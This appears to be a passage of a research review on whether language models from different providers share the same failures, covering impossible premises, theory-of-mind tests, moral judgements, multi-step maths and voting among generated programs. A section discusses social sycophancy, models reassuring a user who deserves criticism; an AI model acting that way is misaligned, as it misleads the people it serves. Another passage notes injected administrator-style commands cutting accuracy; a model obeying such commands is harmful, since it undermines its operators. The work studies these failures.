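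The prompt may have encouraged these failures by asking for a final number in a fixed format. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same models nearly always declined to give a number when information was missing. A model can't do the calculation if a figure is missing, but it can if the premise is impossible, so it has to check whether the story makes sense first. Another weakness of the test is that GPT-4o-mini graded all the replies to unanswerable questions, including its own. If it misses impossible premises when answering, it may also miss them when grading.

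The evidence of overlap is weaker for conflicting instructions. Golsefid appended misleading directions at five levels of force, from a mild suggestion to a command presented as coming from an administrator. Every model's accuracy eventually fell below 80% of its normal level, but GPT-4o-mini reached that point at the second level, phi4-mini at the fourth, and the other two only at the fifth. Conflicting instructions are thus a plausible shared weakness, but these accuracy figures don't show whether the models failed on the same problems.

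### Open-ended prompts

A request such as "write a metaphor about time" has many good answers, so models can give similar ones without any of them being wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that models' answers are far too similar. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models, collected 50 responses to each prompt from each model, and published detailed results for 25 of the models. They then used a program to represent each response as a list of numbers and measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as the highest possible score.

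The similarity between different models' responses averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Pairs of responses to unrelated prompts scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Some responses shared whole phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "with bold, eye-catching" in their advertisements for a phone case. Jiang and colleagues described two main clusters among the metaphors about time, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

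Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). Their main objection is that any two sensible answers to the same prompt will look similar when compared with answers to unrelated prompts, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

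Much of the effect disappears against this stricter baseline. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of the same-model pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported under one setting. Some excess similarity therefore remains within a single model. The average similarity between different models ranges from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end of that range is about the level of the new baseline. The evidence for convergence across providers is therefore weaker than the evidence for repetition within one model.

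Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the claim that the responses form two clusters, but they found hardly more variety. Of 2,150 responses from the original study, 90% compared time to a river and only 3% used weaving. The river appeared in 81% of 750 responses from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Responses about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so they are a poor guide to open-ended prompts in general.

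Whether 81% is excessive depends on what people would write, since the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) instead used answers that volunteers had written for an existing data set, and compared them with responses from 23 downloadable models to 390 prompts in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.75 between different models and 0.66 between people, and the models were more alike than the people in every language except Basque.

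This is the best evidence that models converge more than people do on open-ended prompts, but it includes only about three human answers per prompt and no models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The models' responses were also about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the comparison. Davey and colleagues found that cutting the texts to equal length made little difference to their results on repetition within a single model, but they did not report the same check for comparisons between models.

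Jiang and colleagues also tested how well models judge open-ended responses. They had 25 people rate each of 750 responses and compare each of 500 pairs. They checked how closely scores from 56 language models, six reward models (models trained to score responses) and four judge models matched the average human ratings. The match was clearly worse for responses the human raters disagreed about, and for responses of similar quality.

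Some of that drop would occur with any grader. When 25 raters disagree widely, their average is less precise, and when responses are almost equally good, a grader has little difference to detect. Ratings from a separate group of people would show how much of the drop is due to the models. The comparison is also between each grader and people, not between graders, so the graders may be making different mistakes on the same disputed responses.

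## Do models misjudge the same social and moral situations?

Models from different providers misjudge some of the same social situations. On moral questions, they differ from the human majority in the same way more often than chance would explain. The evidence is more limited than for knowledge questions, because most tests of social reasoning report only an average for each model or type of question. Only a few small studies show which individual questions several models fail.

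### What the tests ask

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. Psychologists often test it with a false-belief task. One kind uses the mislabelled biscuit tin, and another uses an object that someone moves. Adu puts a flower in a chest and leaves the room. While he is away, Lin moves it to a suitcase. The question is where Adu will look when he comes back. To answer, a model has to keep track of where the flower is and where each person last saw it. Adu didn't see the move, so he believes the flower is still in the chest and will look there. As with the tin, the typical error is to give the fact ("suitcase") instead of the belief ("chest"). Harder versions ask what one person thinks another believes, such as where Lin thinks Adu will look.

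Pragmatic tasks test whether a reader can tell what a speaker means when the literal words would mislead, as with sarcasm and hints. In one story, a father has asked his son to clean the kitchen. A pack of flour falls out of a cabinet and bursts, and the father walks in and says that everything is so clean now. To recognize the sarcasm, a reader has to notice that the remark is false and that the father must know it is, because there is flour everywhere. A reader who misses the second point will think the father is sincere but mistaken.

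*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) gave this story to Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini in a set of short psychological tests. Claude and Grok both considered sarcasm but decided that the father had seen only the clean part of the kitchen. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 also lost marks on the same double-bluff story, in which a clever player of hide-and-seek picks the obvious hiding place. These are shared failures on single items, though the models' readings are not absurd. None of the models made a mistake on the stories about lies, jokes, pretending and misunderstandings.

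### Small changes to famous stories

In 2023, Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind might be emerging in language models because they had begun to pass false-belief tasks. Tomer Ullman replied that GPT-3 failed when he made changes to the stories that people would find trivial, such as making a container transparent. They disagreed about whether the models tracked what each character knew or had only learned the pattern of a famous test.

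De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories with the same kinds of change, so that models could not have met them in training. They gave these to the same four models, which all write out their reasoning before answering, and also to Claude with its reasoning turned off. Each story had two questions, and the marks covered both the answer and the explanation. The table gives the share of marks earned:

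| Change to the story | Claude | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3-mini | Claude, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled box is see-through | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Character cannot read the sign | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| A friend has revealed the contents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Character wrote the false label himself | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
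| Flower moves from a clear bag to an aquarium | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flower is on the furniture, not in it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Character hears about the move by phone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Every model failed the story in which Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and Lin moves it on top of a suitcase. The flower is in plain view when Adu comes back, so the expected answer is that he will look on the suitcase. Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and answered that he would look on the chest. Another story, with a clear bag, works the same way, and only GPT-5 earned any marks on it. Among the remaining stories, different models lost marks on different ones, and Claude with reasoning lost none.

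These two stories are good evidence that models from four providers share failures, but those failures cover a narrow range of cases. The models failed when they had to infer that a character would see an object, which De Haan and colleagues suggest requires picturing the scene. They did much better on the see-through box, where the text states that one can see what is inside.

The answer key may also be wrong. Both stories that the models failed include the statement that Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", which makes a reader more likely to choose the old location. De Haan and colleagues tested only models on these stories, and some people might give the same answer as the models.

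Other scores collected by de Haan and colleagues fit the idea that reasoning models attribute false beliefs to characters who have none. On a reworded version of ToMi, the test of generated stories about moved objects, OpenAI's o1 at high effort answered 97% of false-belief questions correctly but only 49% of true-belief questions, where the character knows the facts. o3-mini at high effort scored 99.5% and 28.5%. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38.5% on false-belief questions and 80.5% on true-belief questions. DeepSeek-R1 was more balanced, at 77% and 59.5%, so the bias towards false beliefs may occur mainly in OpenAI's reasoning models. These scores are averages, and some of ToMi's own answers are faulty.

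Another test used long stories in which characters have beliefs about other characters' beliefs. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude without reasoning all made mistakes at the third level of nesting but none at the second, fourth or fifth. De Haan and colleagues report that the models got the same questions wrong. Since the models made no mistakes at deeper levels, the cause was probably something about those questions rather than the depth of nesting.

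### SoMBench: the same categories, but the same items?

*ZenGen* (2026) reports the scores of 20 models on SoMBench, a much larger test with 3,481 questions about 284 social situations. The questions cover beliefs and emotions, social interaction such as bargaining and deception, and social norms. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 72.1%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 69.4% and GPT-5.5 at 69.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63.5%, and Qwen3-8B scored lowest at 42.7%.

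Some kinds of question were hard for nearly every model. The 20 models' average accuracy was 41% on detecting inconsistent beliefs, 42% on inferring deeper motives, 44% on recognising what a remark takes for granted, and 44% on predicting how a conflict will escalate. On questions that link beliefs and desires to actions, the average was 45%, and all 20 models scored between 37% and 52%.

These averages show that the models share a weak category, but not whether they fail the same questions within it. At 45% accuracy, two of the 20 models picked at random must both fail at least 29% of the questions on average. That much overlap isn't evidence of shared errors, because independent errors would produce about 30%.

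Some of the overlap in models' errors also comes from how SoMBench was built. Just over half of its questions (1,777) are harder versions of others. The developers tested many rewrites on several models and favoured those that the models got wrong. Students with a background in psychology then checked the questions, partly by solving them without seeing the official answer. This check makes wrong official answers less likely, but the benchmark still favours questions that models tend to fail.

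Strict scoring makes the models' failures appear to overlap more. Average accuracy was 94% when models had to choose one option, but 56% when they had to choose every correct option. If the right answer is A, B and D, a model that answers A and B and one that answers A and D both fail, although they missed different options. The exact averages are doubtful, because together they imply a higher overall score than the models had, but the gap between the two formats is large.

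### Does longer reasoning change which items fail?

Reasoning at length changes which belief questions at least one model fails. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three theory-of-mind tests to compare reasoning models with models that answer more directly. In every pairing, the reasoning model did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO, which uses conversations. Results were mixed on HiToM, which nests beliefs up to four deep.

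Gong and colleagues also compared Qwen3-32B's correct answers on HiToM with reasoning on and off. At the deepest level, the model answered 58 questions correctly in both modes, 49 only with reasoning on, and 39 only with it off. *ZenGen* says HiToM has 1,200 questions, which would be 240 for each of its five levels if the questions are evenly spread. In that case, the model failed 94 questions in both modes, compared with about 79 if the errors in the two modes were independent, and the correlation φ between those errors is only about 0.25.

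That is low for two versions of one model, and lower than the average of 0.39 between Kohli's nine judge models on a different task. Both versions do poorly on very deep nesting, but each correctly answers many of the questions the other gets wrong. Gong and colleagues do not report the same count for models from different providers.

Gong and colleagues attribute many of the reasoning models' mistakes to overthinking. On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 fell from 84% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69% at its highest, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers were mostly very long. Part of this may be an artefact of the limit on reply length, which was 2,048 tokens (word fragments) where possible. R1's errors cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English text, so some replies may have been cut off before reaching an answer.

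The list of options caused further mistakes. When Gong and colleagues removed the options from HiToM, R1 rose from 55% to 69% and Qwen3-8B with reasoning from 48% to 63%. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B fell from 56% to 51%. In the failures they examined, reasoning models often searched for a justification for one of the listed answers instead of following the story. This is one way a multiple-choice format can create shared failures.

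### Sarcasm, hints and evasions

In a test of indirect speech, models did worst on sarcasm, the type people agreed on most. *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 300 short scenes, each ending in a remark not meant quite literally. The scenes covered sarcasm, mixed signals, strategic politeness, passive aggression and deflection. The models had to pick the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight.

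In one scene, a programmer has accidentally undone most of a team's work for the day, and a teammate sighs, "Well, that went... great." All three people who labelled the scene chose sadness. A model that answered "anger" would be marked wrong, even if it had recognised the sarcasm.

Of the seven models, Llama-3.1-70B scored highest at 25.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest at 13.0%. Random guessing would score 12.5%. No model scored above 18.3% on sarcasm. Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed their average score.

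Chun and colleagues compare the 25% with a human figure of 54%, but that is the share of scenes on which exactly two of the three labellers agreed, not an accuracy. Individual labellers matched the answer key 61% of the time, but this figure is also inflated because the key was largely based on their own votes. Two labellers chose the same emotion in only 32% of comparisons, so a fourth person would probably match the key much less than 61% of the time. The gap between people and models is therefore smaller than it looks.

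Other features of the test lower the models' scores for reasons that have little to do with social understanding:

- **Unreadable replies:** The grading program could not extract an answer from 37% of Gemini's replies and 28% of GPT-5-mini's, and counted them all as wrong.
- **Uneven labels:** "Surprise" is the official answer to 23% of the scenes, so a program that always gave that answer would have beaten six of the seven models.
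- **Split votes:** All three labellers disagreed on 31% of the scenes, and a reviewer then chose the official answer.

Across all seven models, wrong answers leaned towards anger and sadness, while people's disagreements were spread more evenly across emotions. This suggests a shared tendency, but Chun and colleagues do not report which scenes the models failed together. They have released the answers for each scene, so the shared failures could be counted. Seven models with these scores that failed independently would still all fail the same scene about 21% of the time. The actual share would have to be well above that to show more than chance overlap.

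### Wrong, in the minority, or one-sided?

With moral questions, three different things can look like failure. Suppose 100 people judge whether someone was right to skip a friend's wedding:

| What the model does | Example | Several models share it if... |
|---|---|---|
| Gets something wrong | It blames the guest for lying, but the story contains no lie | they misread the same fact or draw the same invalid conclusion |
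| Differs from the majority | It condemns the guest, whom 70 people excuse | they take the same minority view of the same case |
| Gives one answer where people give several | It excuses the guest every time, though people split 50 to 50 | they leave out the same view |

Only the first is clearly an error, since a majority can be wrong. The third can show in repeated answers or in a reply that leaves out the other view, but not in a single verdict.

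### The same verdicts, with different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that leading models depart from human moral judgement on the same items. Three people and seven models judged each of 500 short cases selected from an older test called ETHICS. The cases ask, for example, whether an act is wrong, whether an excuse is reasonable, or whether someone deserves what they expect.

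Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the cases. They agreed with one another more often, on 91.2%. Each case has only two possible verdicts, so these figures reveal roughly how often two of the models depart from the majority together:

each model's departures = about 11.4% of cases

cases on which two models disagree = 8.8%

joint departures = 11.4% − 8.8%/2 = 7.0%

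The subtraction works because whenever two models disagree, exactly one of them departs from the majority. If the models departed independently, two of them would do so on the same case only 1.3% of the time, so φ is about 0.56. The same figures imply that all three models departed from the majority on between 13 and 35 of the 500 cases, compared with fewer than one if they were independent.

Some of these cases may be close calls. The three annotators agreed in 88.1% of pairwise comparisons, so they split two to one on about 90 cases, and another three might reverse some of those majorities. The annotators also came from a pool of only five people with a broadly Central European background.

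In at least one case, several models disagreed with a unanimous human judgment. All three people found it reasonable for a seller to expect good publicity from a customer "because I sold him a nice truck", but the three leading models and both of Google's smaller Gemma models did not. Machidon and colleagues suggest that the people saw recommending a good seller as a fair return, while the models applied a more formal standard of entitlement. Neither view is plainly mistaken, so the models' shared difference from people is not necessarily an error.

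Models can also reach the same verdict as people but give different reasons. In one case, someone is asked about paying cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the cases about excuses, the most common reason was "irrelevant" among people (38%) and "morally wrong" among the leading models (57%).

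In everyday cases of wrongdoing, people and models both cited harm most often. After harm, the leading models gave more weight to respect, while people gave more to honesty and keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists of reasons by dividing the number of reasons on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.69 between two leading models, 0.42 between two people, and 0.35 between a person and a model. A typical model therefore differs from a person only a little more than another person does, and the main difference is that the leading models resemble one another much more than people do.

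Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, found that 13 models also explain their choices in similar ways across six classic dilemmas. The researchers classified the replies using Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. Stages 5 and 6 made up 86% of the models' replies, whereas about half of adults reason mostly at stage 4, which stresses rules and social order. The average stage for each dilemma ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61.

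This is weaker evidence than the comparison by Machidon and colleagues, because language models did the classifying and the human figures are general norms, not answers to the same prompts. It also concerns the style of the models' explanations more than their judgements. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-minded explanations but made choices that fit a lower stage.

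### One verdict where people are divided

When people disagree about a dilemma, models tend to favor one side, and pooling models from several providers helps little. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Each dilemma had an average of 32 reader verdicts. The researchers asked each model for as many verdicts as there were human ones, then measured the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of model replies that answered "acceptable". With only two possible answers, this equals the total variation distance that Kohli used.

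The ten models tested came from six model families, and all are now old. The average distance was 0.23 for the best, OpenAI's o1, and 0.34 for the worst. A council that drew its verdicts from all ten scored 0.22.

The models' answers were close to people's on dilemmas where at least 90% of readers agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the distance rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the council. Chance explains only a small part of that distance, because with 32 replies, even a model whose probabilities matched the human shares exactly would miss by about 0.07.

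Much of the rise would occur with any model that settles on one verdict. If the model always gives the majority's answer, the distance is 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when only 55% do. The larger distance on divided dilemmas therefore shows that models' answers vary much less than people's do, but it is not evidence that models understand these dilemmas less well. Russo and colleagues report that even the best models often gave a single dominant verdict in these cases, usually "acceptable".

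The council's result suggests that models from different providers tend to reach the same verdicts. A distance of 0.30 from an even human split means the council divided roughly 80 to 20. If ten models each held a firm view but were as likely to accept as to reject, their votes would typically fall within about 0.12 of an even split. Either the models judge particular dilemmas alike or they all generally favour one verdict. Russo and colleagues do not report how often pairs of models agree on each dilemma, which would help distinguish these explanations.

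People judged the original posts, while the models judged retellings, which weakens the comparison. To stop models from recognising the forum, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell each post and kept only the 7.2% of retellings that it no longer identified as coming from the forum. If the retelling made the narrator sound more reasonable, all ten models would lean towards "acceptable" together, even if they would have judged the originals as people did.

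The models' reasons also drew on a narrower range of values than people's did. The ten most common values in the models' reasons made up 82% of all their mentions of values, compared with 35% for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. But the models can produce a wider range. When Russo and colleagues prompted them to weigh values sampled from those people cite on similar topics, the average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.08.

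### Siding with the person who asks

Models that lean towards "acceptable" could be showing a form of social sycophancy, in which a model sides with users or protects their feelings when they deserve criticism. For example, a model may reassure someone who asks whether they were wrong to miss their sister's graduation, when most people would tell them to apologise. If models from several providers do this, a user who asks a second one will probably get the same reassurance.

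The results from Russo and colleagues, which include a human baseline, make it plausible that models share this failure. On the most divided dilemmas, where readers were split almost evenly by design, the best models usually excused the person at the centre of the story. But the prompt asked each model to act as an impartial judge of "the main actor" and did not present that person as the user. The leaning may come from a lenient standard or from the retelling, rather than from a tendency to please the user. It could be stronger in real conversations, where the user is plainly the person being judged.

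Changing who tells the story would distinguish leniency from sycophancy. Suppose a man tells a model that he read his flatmate's diary, and then the flatmate describes the same event. A lenient model excuses the man both times, while a sycophantic one excuses him when he asks and blames him when the flatmate asks. The second pattern is an error whether or not reading the diary was wrong, because the facts are the same both times.

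A tendency to side with the user matters most when people largely agree that the user behaved badly. When people are evenly divided, a model that excuses the user still agrees with half of them. But if 28 of 32 people blame the user and models from three providers all reassure the user, the models all disagree with a clear majority on the same dilemma. Averages across all dilemmas would hide such cases, because the models may match people well on the many others where the user did nothing wrong.

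## Do models fail at the same points in multi-step problems?

Models from different providers fail on many of the same multi-step problems. In programming, researchers can read the faulty code, and they often find that the models made the same mistake at the same step. Most other tests mark only the final answer, so they can show that models fail on the same problems but not whether they fail at the same step.

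### One shared hard step

Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model solves it only by getting all ten right. Two models each get nine of the steps right 99% of the time, independently of each other. The tenth step defeats both models on 10% of problems and gives neither any trouble on the rest. Then:

share of problems each model fails = 1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.90 = 17.8%

share both fail = 0.10 + 0.90 × (1 − 0.99⁹)² = 10.7%

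Each model fails on 17.8% of problems, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on only 3.2%. The phi correlation between their errors is 0.51, even though the models behave independently on nine steps out of ten. The hard step contributes to just over half of each model's failures and to 94% of their joint failures.

Adding ordinary steps makes the models look less alike. When problems have 50 ordinary steps instead of nine, each model fails on 46% of them and both fail on 24%, compared with 21% expected by chance, so φ drops to 0.13. A problem's length alone is therefore no reason to expect shared failures.

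Better performance on the ordinary steps, by contrast, raises φ. If both models get each of the nine ordinary steps right 99.9% of the time, each fails on 10.8% of problems, both fail on 10.0%, and φ is 0.92. Models that make fewer errors on the ordinary steps can look more alike because the hard step causes nearly all their remaining failures.

### Problems that defeat every model

The best evidence of steps or problems that every model fails comes from Chen. Its 67 models were current in June 2026 and included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems, which came from MATH-500, an open-ended test of competition mathematics. This all-wrong rate β of 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%) is more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

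Chen also drew smaller groups at random from the 67 models. For two models, the pairwise correlation predicts β exactly. The larger the group, the more the observed rate exceeded a prediction based on the average correlation. For all 67 models, it was 2.5 times the prediction.

A shared hard step would produce this pattern. As a group of models grows, the chance that they all fail independently shrinks towards zero, but they still all fail on problems with a step that none of them can do. Chen proves this for a mathematical model of the same form as the ten-step example, in which a problem either makes every language model fail or leaves them to err independently. However, a wrong answer in the key also makes every model fail, so the pattern doesn't show whether a problem has a hard step or is a faulty item.

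A second set of mathematics problems, all from the hardest level of the same source, gave a similar result. There were 13 problems out of 298, or 4.4% (interval 2.3% to 7.3%), that all 67 models failed.

Faulty items are less of a concern in Chen's programming test, which kept only problems whose known correct Python solution passed the grader. Eighteen models wrote programs for 63 hard contest problems, and all 18 failed on five of them, a β of 7.9% (interval 2.6% to 17.6%). The models' average accuracy was 45%, so if they had failed independently, there would almost certainly have been no problem that all 18 failed. But the correlations between pairs of models predict about three such problems, and five is too close to three to show that the group shares failures beyond what those correlations explain.

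### The effect of answer options

Giving models a list of options can hide problems that none of them can solve. Chen tested 52 models on 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, and at least one model answered each question correctly. Chen then removed the options and gave the same science questions to 18 models. All 18 failed ten of the 79 questions with complete results, a β of 12.7% (interval 6.2% to 22.0%). The 11 models that took both versions averaged 66% accuracy on the shared questions with options and 51% without them.

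Chen concludes that whether a whole group of models fails a question depends more on the question's format than on its subject. Lucky guesses could also explain the result. If 18 models can't solve a question and guess at random among four options, all of them miss it only 0.6% of the time. With 52 models, this almost never happens. Every model may have been unable to solve the same ten questions in either format, with some guessing correctly in the multiple-choice version.

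Models don't guess entirely at random. Answer options also give them legitimate help, because a model that derives an unlisted value can detect that it made a mistake and look for it. Still, an all-wrong rate near zero on a multiple-choice test is poor evidence that each problem is solvable by at least one model in the group. A lucky guess also doesn't help someone who doesn't know which model made it.

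The 12.7% figure depends on how strictly one counts the judge models' verdicts. It may also be too low, because the 51 questions without complete results were harder on average for the models that did answer them.

### The same fault in different programs

A program's source code shows where the reasoning went wrong, which a final answer alone does not. Ron and colleagues used this when they repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-launch experiment. They asked for one program from each of 69 combinations of coding agent system, model and programming language, using five systems, 23 models and three languages. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. Forty-eight programs passed 200 trial cases, and the researchers then ran these on a million random inputs.

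Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The expected number is that high mostly because one program failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, it would be only about 30.

Ron and colleagues traced most of the faulty programs to two of the specification's 15 launch conditions. Both require the smallest circle around three points, which the programs confused with the circle through all three. The specification is clear here, but the geometry is easy to get wrong. Ambiguity in two other conditions caused fewer of the failures. These conditions allow an angle to be measured in two ways that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ under the specification's rule for comparing nearly equal numbers. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on such borderline cases.

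Ron and colleagues also had the programs vote in groups of three, testing all 17,296 possible trios. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They present this as strong evidence that voting is worthwhile.

Their figures also show what voting couldn't fix. Exactly 5,452 trios failed at least once. That is the number one would get if 18 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs and two others shared ten more:

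trios with at least two of the 18 = 153 × 30 + 816 = 5,406

trios with both of the other two = 46

On the 419 inputs, a program picked at random fails 37.5% of the time (18 of 48), and three programs voting together still fail 31%. Most of the improvement in the average comes from outvoting the one very bad program. If this pattern is right and that program is left out, voting lowers the average number of failures only from about 173 to about 123.

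None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, but each of the other four agent systems produced at least one program that did.

A larger study found that models share faults on ordinary contest problems too. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems in five languages. Most of the models were small or old, but the set included GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared which of the remaining tests each program failed.

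The failures of about 66% of pairs of faulty programs overlapped significantly more than chance on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on extreme ones, such as the largest permitted input. Nogueira and colleagues' score for the overlap rises from 2.04 on ordinary inputs to 3.39 on extreme ones, but the score also grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many extreme tests. Converted to φ, the overlap is roughly 0.7 on ordinary inputs and 0.8 on extreme ones. Some of this overlap must come from differences in difficulty between tests, because the calculation treats all tests of the same type as equally hard.

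Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. The best pair of models scored 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS-120B scored alone.

Nogueira and colleagues then read about 650 faulty programs for 15 of the problems. One problem asks whether certain values on a grid are connected. The 34 faulty programs they examined for this problem failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same mistake. They based their answers on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. The same wrong idea can therefore make two programs fail on different inputs, which a count of shared failures would miss.

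### The same calculation, different slips

In arithmetic, models can also fail on the same item for different reasons. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculation tasks in October 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63.0% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%.

The correlations between the models' results ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. Together with the scores, these imply how often two models failed on the same task:

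| Pair | Correlation | Both fail | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 28% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.65 | 42% | 26% |

Even in the first pair, the least correlated of all, ChatGPT-5 failed on about three-quarters of the tasks that Gemini failed.

In one task, the models had to calculate how much $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly. The answer is $53,892.27. ChatGPT-5 gave $53,908.65, Claude gave $53,906.50 and DeepSeek gave $53,890.45. All three failed, but a user who compared their answers would have seen that something was wrong. A long calculation has many possible wrong answers, so a shared failure is often easier to notice there than on a question with four options.

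Rounding or precision problems made up 35% of all errors, calculation mistakes 33%, wrong formulas 13% and wrong assumptions 12%. Herambourg and colleagues conclude that the models could complement one another. That is plausible for slips in arithmetic, but the correlations don't show it, because they are based only on whether each answer was right.

Strict marking also adds to the overlap. Answers had to match the output of Omni Calculator, which employs several of the researchers, to the last displayed digit. Gemini lost a mark for giving a body mass index of 31.8 instead of 31.9. Another task asks for the adult weight of a six-week-old puppy that weighs 3 kg. The official answer uses a rule of thumb that divides the puppy's weight by its age in weeks and multiplies by 52. DeepSeek failed because it used another rule, that a puppy of this age has about a quarter of its adult weight. Any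 other model that used a different rule would also have failed.

### Which kinds of step are hard?

Testing each step separately can show what kind of step causes trouble. *V-REX* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 702 problems about images, each broken into two to six steps. It tested 32 models, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The test measures two abilities separately. In the "planning" task, the model chooses which question to ask next. For example, asking about the condition of the two vehicles helps to decide who caused a car accident, but asking how many vehicles there are does not. In the "following" task, the model receives the right questions in order and must answer them.

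All six models from OpenAI and Google planned worst on problems that involve counting objects or solving word puzzles. They chose the intended question 50% to 64% of the time on these, compared with 70% to 95% on the other three types. This suggests that the models share a weakness at one kind of step, but the averages don't show whether they failed at the same steps. GPT-5 and o3 had failure rates of 42% and 38% on these problems, so they could have failed at entirely different steps.

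How the test was built may also explain part of the weakness. Fan and colleagues had GPT-5 write misleading questions and kept those that most confused another model. They also suggest that people and models may search an image differently. Several search orders can work equally well for counting objects, but only one matches the answer key.

A model can make a mistake along the way and still reach the right final answer. GPT-5 did so in 84% of cases after at least one planning mistake, but in only 54% after at least one wrong answer to an intermediate question. All the larger models also recovered more often from planning mistakes. This is partly due to the study's design, because a model that chose an unhelpful question still received a correct reply, while a wrong answer stayed in the record for the model to build on.

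A shared hard step has less effect when models can recover from errors. In the ten-step example, suppose each model has an even chance of recovering from an error at the hard step. Each model then fails 5% of problems because of that step, instead of 10%. If the models recover independently, the step causes both to fail on the same 2.5% of problems. If they always recover on the same problems, it causes both to fail on the same 5%.

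Recovery is least likely when a model settles on a wrong approach early. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, measured how uncertain a model was about each word fragment and used this to try to predict whether its final answer would be wrong. For some combinations of model and test, uncertainty in the opening part of the reasoning predicted failure better than uncertainty across the whole, which suggests that the model committed to a wrong path early. For others, uncertainty built up until the end. The paper's predictions about the two patterns held in 20 of 23 combinations.

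A model that commits early to one approach can repeat the same wrong answer on every run, so asking it again is a poor check. Thoria and colleagues analysed models one at a time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several downloadable models. Testing whether a second model would be a better check would require comparing the approaches that different models settle on for the same problem.

A single step can also be hard because it requires many facts at once. A Harvard study, *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026), defines relational complexity as the number of independent things a solver must combine in one step. In one type of puzzle, the last number in a row depends on all the others, so longer rows are more complex. In the row 2, 5, 7, for example, the last number is the sum of the first two.

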